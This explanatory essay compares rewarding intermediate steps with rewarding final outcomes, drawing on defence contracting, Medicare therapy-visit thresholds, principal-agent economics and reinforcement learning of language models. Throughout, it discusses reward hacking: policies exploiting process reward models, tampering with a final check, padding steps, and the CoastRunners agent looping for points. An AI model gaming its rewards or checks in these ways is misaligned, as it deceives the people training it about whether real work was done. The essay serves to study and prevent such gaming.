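# Does rewarding intermediate progress invite gaming that rewarding only the final outcome avoids?

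## Paying for steps and paying for results

An outcome reward comes once, at the end of a task, for the finished result, while a step reward comes during the work, for one step or stage of it. Employers and public buyers have long used both, as have people who train AI systems by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program makes many attempts at a task, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. With either kind of reward, whoever does the work can raise the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This is called gaming in a workplace and reward hacking in AI research. Recent writers on AI disagree about which kind of reward invites more of it.

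### How contracts pay

Suppose a city hires a firm to build payroll software. The city could pay a piece rate, a fixed sum for each unit of work the firm delivers, such as a screen or report. It could agree on milestone payments, which Dunn (2019), in *Milestone Payments*, defines as a series of payments that each fall due when the performer accomplishes a defined objective. Here the objectives might be an approved design, then a clean transfer of the old employee records, then a month of running alongside the old system without errors. Or the city could pay on completion, with the full price due only once the software pays everyone the right amount.

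In real contracts, payment during the work doesn't always depend on achieving a step. *Contract Financing* (2024), a study by Congress's auditor, the GAO, reports that the US Department of Defense made about $22 billion of "performance-based payments", which are similar to milestone payments, in fiscal year 2023. The department made a further $28 billion of "progress payments", which cover a share of the contractor's costs as the contractor incurs them (80% for large firms, 95% for small ones) and require no particular achievement. Shipbuilders and construction firms typically receive another kind of progress payment, based on the percentage or stage of completion, so a bridge would usually be paid for that way.

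The government can also recover all of its milestone payments if a contractor defaults. Under the FAR's *Subpart 32.10* (2026), part of the codified rules for federal purchasing, these performance-based payments are financing and do not count as payment for accepted items. A payroll firm that collected for its design on such terms and then walked away would owe the money back, which makes the payment closer to a loan against the outcome than to a separate reward. In AI training, step rewards usually count towards the total however the attempt ends, unless the designer adds a way to take them back.

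Whether something counts as a step or an outcome depends partly on how someone writes the deal. In the FAR's example, an order for ten airplanes at $1 million each contains ten deliverable items, but an order for the same ten airplanes as one $10 million lot contains only one. Likewise, a solved coding problem is the whole outcome in a programming contest but a small step in a month-long software project.

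### Reinforcement learning in brief

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat. At each moment the thermostat can turn the heater on or off, and it gets a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy, the rule for choosing what to do at a given temperature, is more or less random at first, so the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, training makes the choices that led to more reward more likely, and the thermostat learns a sensible policy, such as heating when the room is cold.

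What training pushes up is the return, the total reward over one attempt:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Textbooks usually shrink the later terms by a discount factor. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all language-model training omits this factor, so the plain sum is enough here.

For a language model, the policy is the model itself. Its actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it writes one at a time, and an attempt is one full response or one full session of tool use. With an outcome reward, every term in the sum is zero except the last. A step reward makes some of the earlier terms nonzero as well. AI researchers loosely call outcome rewards "sparse" and step rewards "dense".

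### Three rewards for language models

The first reward to spread widely was a learned preference score, the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the method. People ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned from those rankings to give higher scores to the responses people preferred. The policy, which is the model being trained, then wrote a response to a prompt and received a single score from the reward model at the end. Before that, the only feedback was a penalty at each token for drifting from the starting model.

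Ordinary RLHF already gives a single reward at the end, based on a noisy judgement. The people who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of people whose data they had not been trained on about 70% of the time.

A verifiable reward replaces the judgement with an automatic check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, is the standard example. On mathematics problems, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. On competition programming problems, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. The reasoning in between was not scored, apart from a reward for following the required format. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

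The third kind of reward comes from a process reward model (PRM), a trained model that scores each step of another model's answer. Lambert says its training labels are typically +1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an incorrect one. He cautions that the labels mark whether a step is correct, not whether the solution is on the right path. For example, a line of algebra can be correct without helping to solve the problem.

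Process reward models (PRMs) became well regarded because of results like those in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). In its experiment, each reward model picked one of 500 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem. Models trained on step labels picked significantly better than those trained on outcome labels. But the experiment only tested choosing among existing solutions, so no policy was being trained to maximize the reward models' scores and none had the chance to game them.

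### When the reward comes and how someone measures it

Arguments about step and outcome rewards often run two questions together. One is when the reward arrives. The other is how well the payer can measure the thing it rewards. Either answer to one can go with either answer to the other, in payroll software as much as in AI:

| | An automatic check sets the reward | A judgement, or a model trained on judgements, sets it |
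|---|---|---|
| **Once, at the end** | A trial payroll run matches the known correct amounts. In AI: a verifiable reward | Staff rate the finished system. In AI: ordinary RLHF |
| **During the work** | The transferred records match the originals. In AI: automatically checked milestones | A consultant grades each design document. In AI: a PRM |

The bottom-left cell gets the least attention in this argument, but people do work on it. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) studies models that operate phone apps. The concern is that these agents exploit the biases of whatever verifies their steps and collect reward without getting nearer to the goal. The paper proposes keeping the step rewards but tying them to objective, checkable milestones.

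DeepSeek's design also reflects a concern about the reward measure that applies to rewards for both steps and results. The company avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, "whether outcome-based or process-based", because it had seen models hack them in large-scale training. For general requests, which have no automatic check, it used a learned preference score that judged only the final summary of each response, not the reasoning before it. DeepSeek used this score only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in its final stage because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, longer training on it may lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore saw a risk of gaming even in a reward given only at the end. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a similar risk with PRMs, which are also learned models and are trained on imperfect labels. A policy that trains directly on their scores can exploit their systematic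 errors without reasoning any better.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* includes a small demonstration of the difference. Two sets of its reward models were trained on a single label per solution, right or wrong. For one set, the label came from checking the final answer. For the other, it came from a large PRM's judgment of the whole solution. The second set did noticeably better. The paper points to the weakness of final-answer checking, which passes solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning.

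The most common comparison, between a PRM and a verifiable reward, is therefore hard to interpret. It changes both when the reward is given and what it measures, so either change could cause a difference in gaming. The terminology is also confusing. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in training, calls the single RLHF score "dense", and other researchers use the same word for partial credit on a finished program. Both are outcome rewards, because they are given once, at the end.

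### Why anyone pays for steps

Even if paying for steps carries extra risks, buyers have reasons to do it, the most obvious being that contractors need cash before the work is finished. Weapon systems take years to build and require a lot of money up front. GAO explains that financing along the way steadies the contractor's cash flow and reduces its need to borrow, and that the government can get lower prices or faster deliveries in return. Under the department's own pricing guidelines, the suggested profit is 1 to 2 percent lower when the department provides the financing. The payroll firm is in the same position on a smaller scale. If the city paid only on completion, the firm might have to cover a year or two of salaries first, and it would either add the interest to its price or decline to bid.

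A firm that is paid only on success bears the whole cost of failure, even when the failure has nothing to do with its effort. Milestones also let the two sides divide that cost. Dunn, who writes about research agreements outside the ordinary purchasing rules, says a poorly financed small company may need one or two "soft" milestones at the start, for something as slight as holding an organisational meeting. Dunn adds that in a project with a high chance of technical failure, the payments may add up to less than the estimated cost, so that the company shares the loss. NASA's agreement with SpaceX for the Falcon 9 rocket released some government payments only when specified amounts of outside capital had come in.

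Buyers can also learn from a missed milestone. According to Dunn, managers should ask why it was missed, and then decide whether to continue, redefine the objective or stop. But milestones take work to set and approve. In one early project, they covered the separate tasks of every company involved, and the programme manager spent an inordinate amount of time approving them. GAO found that agreeing on a schedule of payable events can take months, and that such schedules suit stable production lines with well-defined events. Where measurable milestones are hard to identify, contracting officers more readily pay a share of costs instead.

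A language model has no salaries to cover. Its difficulty is the buyer's lack of information in a more severe form, and researchers call it credit assignment: when one score arrives at the end, which of the earlier choices earned it? DeepSeek's training method shows how blunt the usual answer is. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and each answer $i$ gets an "advantage" that compares its reward with those of the group:

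$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and receive a reward of 1, and the other twelve receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, whether it belongs to a sound step or a mistake. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

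The problem grows with the length of the attempt. In one setup that Zhang cites, agents fixing real software bugs took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. An agent that makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and then acts correctly for dozens more gets the same penalty for every turn, whereas a step reward could in principle penalize only the third.

How much a learner needs step feedback is less clear than it used to be. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, notes that researchers have since trained good models directly on outcomes, or derived step labels automatically from outcomes, and suggests that the statistical advantage of step feedback may be less fundamental than people thought. DeepSeek's result is consistent with this. Still, a model can learn from outcome rewards only when some of its attempts succeed, so the case for step rewards is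 probably strongest on long tasks that the model almost always fails.

### Two opposite beliefs

Yang and colleagues argue that sparse rewards are harder to hack "precisely because they offer fewer degrees of freedom". In their view, each extra reward that a designer adds to speed up learning gives the policy one more thing to exploit. They don't claim that sparse rewards are safe in every respect, since a model rewarded only for its final result can be right for the wrong reasons. Step-level feedback can keep the model's reasoning on course if someone with enough expertise specifies it carefully. Otherwise, the model may learn to insert the transition words and logical markers of rigorous reasoning without doing the reasoning.

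Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that people typically expect dense rewards to reduce hacking, because rewards on the process leave the model less room to hack. For example, a table in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists outcome reward models as "easier to hack" and process reward models as "harder to hack".

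The two camps seem to be counting different things. Yang and colleagues count the places where a policy can push the reward up. If the city pays for the payroll system on completion, the firm has one test to fake, but paying at fifteen milestones gives it fifteen. The other camp counts the routes to the reward. If the city looks only at the final test, the firm can pass by any route, including typing the test month's salaries into the software by hand. A milestone for a working tax calculation would close off that route, if the city could tell a working calculation from a fake one.

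These effects can both be real. An extra check that is hard to fake removes more ways to game the reward than it adds, while one that is easy to fake mostly adds another target for gaming. So neither belief holds for step rewards in general, and much depends on the quality of the step measure. Wong and colleagues tested a form of the second belief and found no significant difference in hacking, but their dense reward was partial credit for the tests that a finished program passed, so they did not test rewards given during the work.

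## Why a reward for part of the work distorts the rest

When a payer rewards one part of a job, the worker has a reason to take time away from the other parts. Economists modeled this mathematically in the late 1980s and early 1990s, assuming that the payer sees some results of the work but not the effort behind them. They had human workers in mind, but most of the argument applies wherever effort is limited and some uses of it raise the reward more than others.

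### Two tasks and one supply of effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying schoolteachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking and good writing. In the standard economic model, the worker had only one task, so the model could represent only the supporters' view.

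In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the worker splits effort among several tasks, $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$. The effort costs the worker $C(t)$ and is worth $B(t)$ to the payer. The payer sees only noisy signals of the effort, $x$, and pays a fixed sum $\beta$ plus a rate $\alpha_i$ for each signal:

$$w = \alpha_1 x_1 + \dots + \alpha_k x_k + \beta$$

The best contract of this form makes the following quantity as large as possible:

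$$B(t) - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r\, \alpha^{T} \Sigma\, \alpha$$

This is the value of the work, minus its cost to the worker, minus the cost to the worker of the risk from noisy pay. $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, and $\Sigma$ describes the errors in the signals. The payer chooses the rates, but the worker chooses $t$, adding effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns.

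If effort on one task doesn't affect the cost of effort on another, the payer can set each rate separately. But a teacher who has spent the afternoon on test drills has less time and energy for essays. Suppose the school can measure the tested skills (task 1) and can't measure the rest (task 2). The best rate for the tested skills is then

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

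where the subscripts on $B$ and $C$ mark derivatives and $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance of the error in the test. In the numerator, $B_1$ is the value of a little more effort on tested skills. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of other teaching that the teacher gives up in exchange, and $B_2$ is what that teaching was worth. When the loss is larger than the gain, the formula gives a negative rate. A teacher could then lower the scores at no cost to collect more, so the school may do best to pay nothing for scores, even if the test is perfectly accurate.

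The distortion arises only if the tasks compete. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach the rest, $C_{12}$ is negative, and paying teachers for test scores encourages them to teach both.

In Holmström and Milgrom's home remodelling example, an owner can easily check whether a contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without some of that unmeasured care, and an hour of work toward either goal tires the contractor equally. They prove that the best linear contract is then a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

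The proof assumes that people will work a certain number of hours without extra pay. Under a fixed price, the contractor doesn't care how those hours are divided between finishing on time and working carefully, and so is willing to divide them as the owner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor puts every hour into finishing on time.

The assumption of willing work doesn't fully apply to AI. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if every attempt earns the same reward, so the equivalent of a fixed wage is no training. But a weak incentive does have a counterpart. DeepSeek, for example, used a learned preference score only near the end of training, which limited how far its policy could adapt to that score.

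Besides weakening incentives, payers can measure the neglected task better or split the job. Holmström and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay piece rates often monitor quality carefully too. In the paper's analysis of job design, one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and another should get the rest, with weaker incentives.

### Whether the measure moves with the value

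Sometimes a payer has only one measure, and several activities raise it. The economist George Baker analysed this problem in 1992, and *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, a Nobel Prize lecture (Holmström, 2016), gives a simple version. The worker chooses two kinds of effort, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the second is manipulation. The payer benefits only from the first, so the benefit is $B = e_1$, but the measure counts both, so $x = e_1 + e_2$. Paying for the measure causes waste even though the measure has no random error.

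Suppose the efforts cost the worker $\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1^2 + e_2^2)$. A worker paid at rate $\alpha$ then chooses $e_1 = e_2 = \alpha$, which produces a value of $\alpha$ at a cost of $\alpha^2$. The gain, value minus cost, is zero at a rate of 1 and largest at a rate of ½, where it is ¼. If the payer could reward $e_1$ alone, the gain would be ½.

The same calculation works for any weights. Let $p$ list what each activity is really worth and $g$ list how much each one raises the measure. With this cost function, the largest possible gain is

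$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|p|^2 \cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. When the arrows point the same way, the payer loses nothing. When they are at right angles, the measure is useless as a basis for pay, however accurately the payer can read it. In the example the angle is 45 degrees, and half the possible gain disappears.

In Baker's analysis, how well a measure works as a basis for pay therefore depends on whether extra effort that raises the measure also raises the value. A past correlation between the two doesn't establish this. Good software firms may write longer documentation than bad ones, so a city could find that page counts predict which payroll systems work. If it then paid by the page, firms would write more pages, but the systems wouldn't necessarily work better. In Baker's model, the worker also learns about the circumstances before acting,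 and can put effort wherever it raises the measure most, whether or not that work is useful.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* did not train a policy, so its experiment showed only that a process reward model's scores correlate with quality. Baker's condition concerns what happens to quality when a policy changes its answers to raise those scores.

Holmström's main real-world case is the American bank Wells Fargo, which gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell more products to existing customers. As the goals tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These empty accounts raised measured sales but brought in only about $2.6 million, and the bank later paid $185 million in penalties. Real and fake selling both counted in full, much as $e_1$ and $e_2$ do in the example.

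### Pay that jumps at a target

How a reward is paid matters as well as what it measures. Suppose a salesperson gets a $1,000 bonus for making 20 sales in a month. If they have only 12 sales with two days left, the bonus is out of reach, so they may hold back new orders to get a head start on next month. A salesperson who already has 20 sales has the same reason to wait. Holmström describes this kind of gaming as common. If the firm instead paid $50 per sale, each sale would earn $50 whenever it was made, so nobody would gain by delaying one.

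A contract with a target can come close to ideal if workers can't see their results along the way, but workers who can watch their results and adjust can exploit the target. The economist James Mirrlees studied the first case, in which a worker picks a level of effort once and random luck with a bell-shaped distribution is then added to the result. Very bad results are overwhelming evidence of low effort, so a payer can set a low cutoff, punish anything below it harshly, and come as close as desired to the ideal outcome.

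Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, analysed a worker who can watch and adjust throughout. They proved that the best contract pays a linear function of the totals. If the payer can observe several kinds of event, the contract counts how often each kind occurs and gives each its own rate. The proof needs some specific assumptions:

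- The worker's dislike of risk doesn't change with wealth (economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or exponential utility).
- Effort has a cost in money, such as earnings given up elsewhere.
- The worker controls the average rate at which results accumulate, and random fluctuations of constant size do the rest.
- The worker sees the results so far before choosing the next effort, and gets paid at the end of the period.

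Under the first two assumptions, a worker who has had a lucky start faces the same choice as one who has had an unlucky start. The best incentive is therefore the same at every moment, and adding up identical incentives makes pay linear in the total.

The result is less reliable over long periods. In their 1991 paper, Holmström and Milgrom say it suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Sannikov (2008) also let the worker act continuously and found that the optimal contract resembles theirs over short intervals. Holmström also cites later work that defends linear pay on other grounds. In a 2015 paper by Carroll, for example, a linear contract guarantees the payer a minimum gain even when the payer knows little about what the worker can do.

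The constant rate protects the firm, whether it pays $50 at each sale or $50 times the total at the end of the month. Both schemes pay the same amount and give the same incentive to make another sale, so the argument for a constant rate doesn't favour outcome rewards. Many outcome rewards in AI don't have a constant rate. A verifiable reward that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail jumps at a target, just like the $1,000 bonus. Partial credit for each test passed is closer to linear.

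The comparison has limits, because a language model that answers one question can't save its effort for a later month. It better fits an agent that runs the tests as it works on a long task. Such an agent can see when it is far from passing, and more honest work may then add nothing to its expected reward.

### Ten hours of work

Linear pay doesn't stop a worker from cutting quality. Suppose a worker, human or machine, has 10 hours. A careful step takes 1 hour and adds 1 unit of value. A careless step takes half an hour and adds 0.2 units. The payer can count the steps but can't tell the two kinds apart.

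If the payer gives 1 per step, an hour of careless work earns 2 and an hour of careful work earns 1, so in 10 hours the worker takes 20 careless steps, collects 20 and produces 4 units of value. If the payer could reward the true value instead, an hour of careful work would earn 1 and an hour of careless work only 0.4, so the worker would take 10 careful steps and produce 10 units.

Cutting the rate per step doesn't solve the problem on its own. At 0.1 per step, careless work still earns twice as much per hour. It does help if the payer also rewards the true value. With $a$ for each step and $b$ for each unit of value, the worker compares

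$$\text{careful: } a + b \qquad\qquad \text{careless: } 2a + 0.4b$$

and works carefully as long as $a$ is less than $0.6b$. With $b = 1$, a step reward of 0.5 does no harm, while one of 0.7 brings back the careless steps. Designers can also build step rewards that cancel out over a whole attempt, a method called potential-based shaping.

Better checking of the steps also works. Suppose the payer catches some share $q$ of the careless steps and pays nothing for them. An hour of careless work then earns $2(1-q)$ on average, which is less than the 1 earned by an hour of careful work if $q$ is above one half. If the payer catches 60% of careless steps, 20 careless steps earn 8 on average, while 10 careful steps earn 10.

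So far outcome pay has worked perfectly because we assumed the payer could see the work's true value. In practice the payer sees only a final measure. Suppose the worker can make that measure read 10 by tampering with it for 2 hours, whatever the work is worth. Honest work takes all 10 hours to reach the same reading. A worker who would rather have the other 8 hours free will tamper and stop, and the payer will get nothing of value.

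A language model gains nothing from free time, so the two plans would score the same if honest work always succeeded. But honest work often fails in training. If honest attempts end with an average reading of 7 while tampering reliably gives 10, reinforcement learning will favour tampering once the model has happened to try it.

| What the payer rewards | What the worker does | Reward | True value |
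|---|---|---|---|
| Each step, with no check on care | 20 careless steps | 20 | 4 |
| True value | 10 careful steps | 10 | 10 |
| A final measure that takes 2 hours to fake | 2 hours of tampering | 10 | 0 |
| Each step, with 60% of careless steps caught | 10 careful steps | 10 | 10 |

With these numbers, step pay produces 4 units even when the steps are badly checked, while an outcome reward that is easy to fake produces 0. This assumes the worker can't also fake the step count. If faking the final measure took 11 hours instead of 2, outcome pay would produce all 10 units again. Which reward produces more therefore depends on how many careless steps the payer catches and how much effort it takes to fake the final measure, so the example doesn't show that either is better in general.

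### Learning which steps mattered from the result alone

Step rewards show a learner which steps were good, so someone designing the rewards might accept some distortion. That reason would be weaker if the learner could identify the good steps from final results. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a learner can do this under certain conditions.

They consider a fixed set of recorded attempts, all made by some older policy. One version of the records lists the reward for every step, and the other gives only the total for each attempt. To learn from the totals, their method finds step rewards that add up to them as closely as possible, then trains as if those step rewards had been recorded. Similarly, a shopper with old grocery bills for enough different baskets could use the totals to predict what a new basket will cost.

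The main theorem limits how wrong these predictions can be. For a new policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true average total and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average total that the filled-in rewards predict. Then, up to a constant,

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models (which must include the true one), and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The error shrinks as the records grow. But because of the factor $H^{3/2}$, doubling the number of steps multiplies the records needed for a given error by eight, if everything else stays the same.

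The data-coverage condition is expressed through $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$. For each situation and action, a ratio compares how often the new policy reaches that situation and takes that action with how often the old policy did. $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is the largest of these ratios, so it is small when the old records contain plenty of examples of each thing the new policy does. Requiring the records to contain the new policy's whole sequence of actions would be a much harder condition to meet. For example, a task might have ten steps with two options at each, and the old policy might have tossed a coin every time. A new policy that always follows one sequence makes each choice twice as often as the old policy did, so $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is 2, but it follows the whole sequence 1,024 times as often.

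It is surprising that the weaker condition is enough, because errors in different steps could cancel out in the old totals but not in the new ones. The proof relies on situations that many attempts pass through. Attempts with different beginnings continue from the same situation, so mistakes about the beginnings can't always be offset by mistakes about the endings. Those that aren't offset would show up as errors in the recorded totals.

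This argument fits language models poorly. If each token counts as a step, the situation includes all the text so far, so two attempts with different beginnings never arrive at the same situation. The paper acknowledges that the easier condition then essentially becomes the harder one. In the coin-toss example, $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ would rise from 2 to 1,024. The theorem is more useful for something like a robot, where what happens next may depend only on its present position.

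Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also examine a common way to derive step rewards from final results, which is to have a policy finish the task many times from a given point and measure how often it succeeds. They prove that rewarding each action for the *expected result* after it can lead to a worse policy, while rewarding the *improvement* over what the policy would normally achieve from the point where the action is taken leaves the best policy unchanged.

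Suppose a payroll firm can either adapt an existing package, which reliably gives a final result worth 0.7, or build a new system. If it chooses the new system, its usual methods would then give only 0.2, but the best next move would give 1. Rewarding the expected result after each of the two moves gives the package 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 and the new system 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the firm picks the worse option. Suppose instead that each move is rewarded by how much it improves the expected result, which starts at 0.7 because the firm would normally choose the package. The package then gets 0 + 0, and the new system gets −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, which is exactly how much better its final result is.

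The main theorem covers only fixed records, but reinforcement learning usually collects new attempts as it goes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to that setting, with more mixed results. It gives a method that learns efficiently from totals when a related coverage measure is small. But it also constructs a two-step task in which the number of attempts needed to learn from totals grows exponentially with $d$, the number of dimensions in the reward function. With a reward at each step, known methods need only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The paper also shows that fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards can leave the learner stuck, no longer collecting useful data. So step feedback can still greatly help a learner that has to explore.

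These theorems assume that the recorded total accurately measures what the payer wants, apart from some noise, so they don't address tampering. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a model trained only on final outcomes must learn something about the steps if it predicts outcomes accurately and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. Tampering would undermine the second condition, and the guarantee weakens when knowing which steps are correct leaves the outcome uncertain. In the 10-hour example, a worker who fakes the final measure gets a reading of 10 without taking any good steps, so a learner could not tell from that reading which steps were worth taking.

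## Adding steps that earn reward but do no work

Padding means adding steps that earn reward but don't advance the work. It differs from the careless work in the 10-hour example because each extra step can be done well. If a payroll firm earns a fee for every report it delivers, it could write forty accurate reports for a city that needs ten, and checking the quality of each report wouldn't reveal the problem.

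Suppose the payer adds up a score for each step and then adds a reward for the final result:

$$G = \alpha\,(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n) + R$$

Suppose the return is $R + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k$, where $R$ is the reward for the result, $s_k$ is the score of step $k$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on step scores. An extra step that leaves the result unchanged raises the return by $\alpha s_{n+1}$. If every acceptable step scores above zero, the return keeps growing with the number of steps, and padding is worthwhile whenever a step's reward exceeds the expense of producing it. That expense limits padding when a therapist has to visit a patient's home, which costs money, but a language model can add another line of text with almost no compute.

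### Medicare's therapy thresholds

The best-documented human case comes from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, which pays private agencies to treat patients at home. From October 2000, Medicare paid a set price for each 60-day episode of care, and much more if the episode included at least ten visits for physical, occupational or speech therapy. The extra money was meant to ensure that patients who needed therapy got it. Benesch's *Senate Finance Committee Report on Therapy Utilization in Home Health* (2011), a law firm's summary of a Senate investigation, reports that going from nine visits to ten raised the payment by 97.5% on average.

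The jump was about $2,200, according to letters that two senators sent to the companies in May 2010, which appear in the Senate Finance Committee's *Baucus, Grassley Question For-Profit Home Health Agencies*. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, reports in *Home health services* (2010) that a typical home visit of any kind cost $113 in 2007. Therapy visits may cost somewhat more. At these figures, an agency that had planned seven therapy visits could spend about $340 on three more and collect an extra $2,200, but an eleventh visit would cost another $113 and bring no extra payment.

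Visit counts clustered as expected from this arithmetic. The senators' letters cite a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of Amedisys, one of the largest for-profit agencies, in which patients with ten visits outnumbered patients with nine by three to one. Across the industry, the share of episodes with 10 to 13 therapy visits grew from 11% in 2002 to 15% in 2007, while the shares just below and above that range hardly changed. MedPAC found that patients' characteristics didn't explain the pattern.

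In 2008 Medicare replaced the single threshold with three, at 6, 14 and 20 visits, and made payments rise gradually in between. This lowered the payment for episodes with 10 to 13 visits and raised it on both sides. The table gives each group's share of all home health episodes:

| Therapy visits in the episode | 2002 | 2007 | 2008 | Change in payment in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 9 | About 9% | About 9% | 12% | Up 30% |
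| 10 to 13 | 11% | 15% | Close to 11% | Down |
| 14 or more | About 12% | About 12% | 15% | Up 26% |

MedPAC called this the fastest one-year change in therapy use since the payment system began. At Amedisys, the percentage of patients getting exactly ten visits fell by half, while the percentage getting 14 rose by a third and the percentage getting 20 by 41%. Patients' needs do not easily explain this, because there was no reason for them to shift towards 6, 14 and 20 visits in the same year that the payments did.

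The counts don't show how many visits were unnecessary, though. An agency could reach a threshold by seeking out patients who needed that much therapy, and some patients may have benefited from moving up to 14 visits. Company documents give more direct evidence of padding. The Senate Finance Committee's *Staff report on home health and the Medicare therapy threshold* (2011) examined four large for-profit companies. All four had visit patterns that followed the thresholds, and at three of them (Amedisys, Gentiva and LHC Group) investigators found documents encouraging staff to aim for profitable numbers of visits.

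The Senate Finance Committee's *Baucus, Grassley Uncover Gaming of the Medicare System* (2011), which summarises the report, describes managers urging therapists to meet a ten-visit target and an "A-Team" that designed programmes around the most profitable treatment patterns. Benesch describes training material that counted the episodes ending at five visits, one short of a threshold, and included the question "Could we have done one more visit?" One company ranked its teams against one another in a way that pushed visits towards profitable levels, and paid bonuses to the highest-ranked teams. A former Amedisys employee said the tenth visit "was not always medically necessary".

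Federal auditors also questioned many of these visits. AAPC, an association of medical coders, reports that a series of audits disallowed between 22% and 88% of the reviewed claims that had 10 to 12 therapy visits. That range is too wide to give a reliable rate for the whole industry, especially if the auditors chose claims that already looked suspicious.

The fourth company, Almost Family, denied pressuring its staff. AAPC quotes the company's chief executive as saying that head office didn't dictate care plans to local clinicians. In *Expect Therapy Pay Changes in Wake of Senate Report*, an article in the trade newsletter Eli's Rehab Report, the head of a home care association blames the payment model for discouraging agencies from tailoring care to each patient's needs. The Senate investigators partly agreed, since they recommended removing therapy visits from the payment formula.

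Medicare did so in 2020. MedPAC's *The impact of recent changes to the home health prospective payment system* (2026) compares care in 2023 with what the 2016–2019 trends would have predicted. Patients got 2.4 fewer therapy visits per stay than predicted, and 15.9 visits in total instead of 18.8. At the end of their care, they could move around and look after themselves about as well as predicted. The rate of potentially preventable hospital stays was 2.1 percentage points below the predicted 10.3%, although slightly fewer patients than predicted returned to living in the community without home health care.

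If most of the missing therapy visits had been useful, patients would probably have done worse. But the commission warns against attributing the whole drop to the new formula. Nursing visits also fell, by 0.7 per stay, even though the reform didn't change how Medicare paid for them. Staff shortages and the lasting effects of the pandemic may therefore explain part of the fall in therapy too.

### Padding a list of milestones

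Medicare's agencies could earn more by adding visits because they had wide discretion over how many to provide. A contractor with a milestone contract usually has less discretion. The contract lists the milestones and their prices before the work starts, so a firm with fifteen milestones can't collect more by adding a sixteenth. It would have to pad the list during negotiations, perhaps by splitting one real achievement into three or adding events that require little effort. Dunn's "soft" milestones fit that description, but buyers agree to them knowingly.

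There is little direct evidence that contractors pad milestones. Well-known audits of interim payments mostly deal with payers rewarding programmes generously while they fall behind. Many of these payments are award fees, which officials set by grading a contractor's performance at intervals. In 2005 the GAO criticised the Pentagon for paying billions of dollars in award fees regardless of how its programmes turned out, and in 2018 NASA's inspector general questioned some of the fees NASA had paid Boeing for its work on the late and over-budget Space Launch System rocket. These audits don't show contractors adding useless steps.

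A language model that earns a score for each step is more like a home health agency than a milestone contractor, in that it normally decides how many steps to write and nobody agrees on the steps in advance.

### Empty steps in mathematics answers

Reinforcement learning produced a similar problem before anyone applied it to reasoning in language models. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

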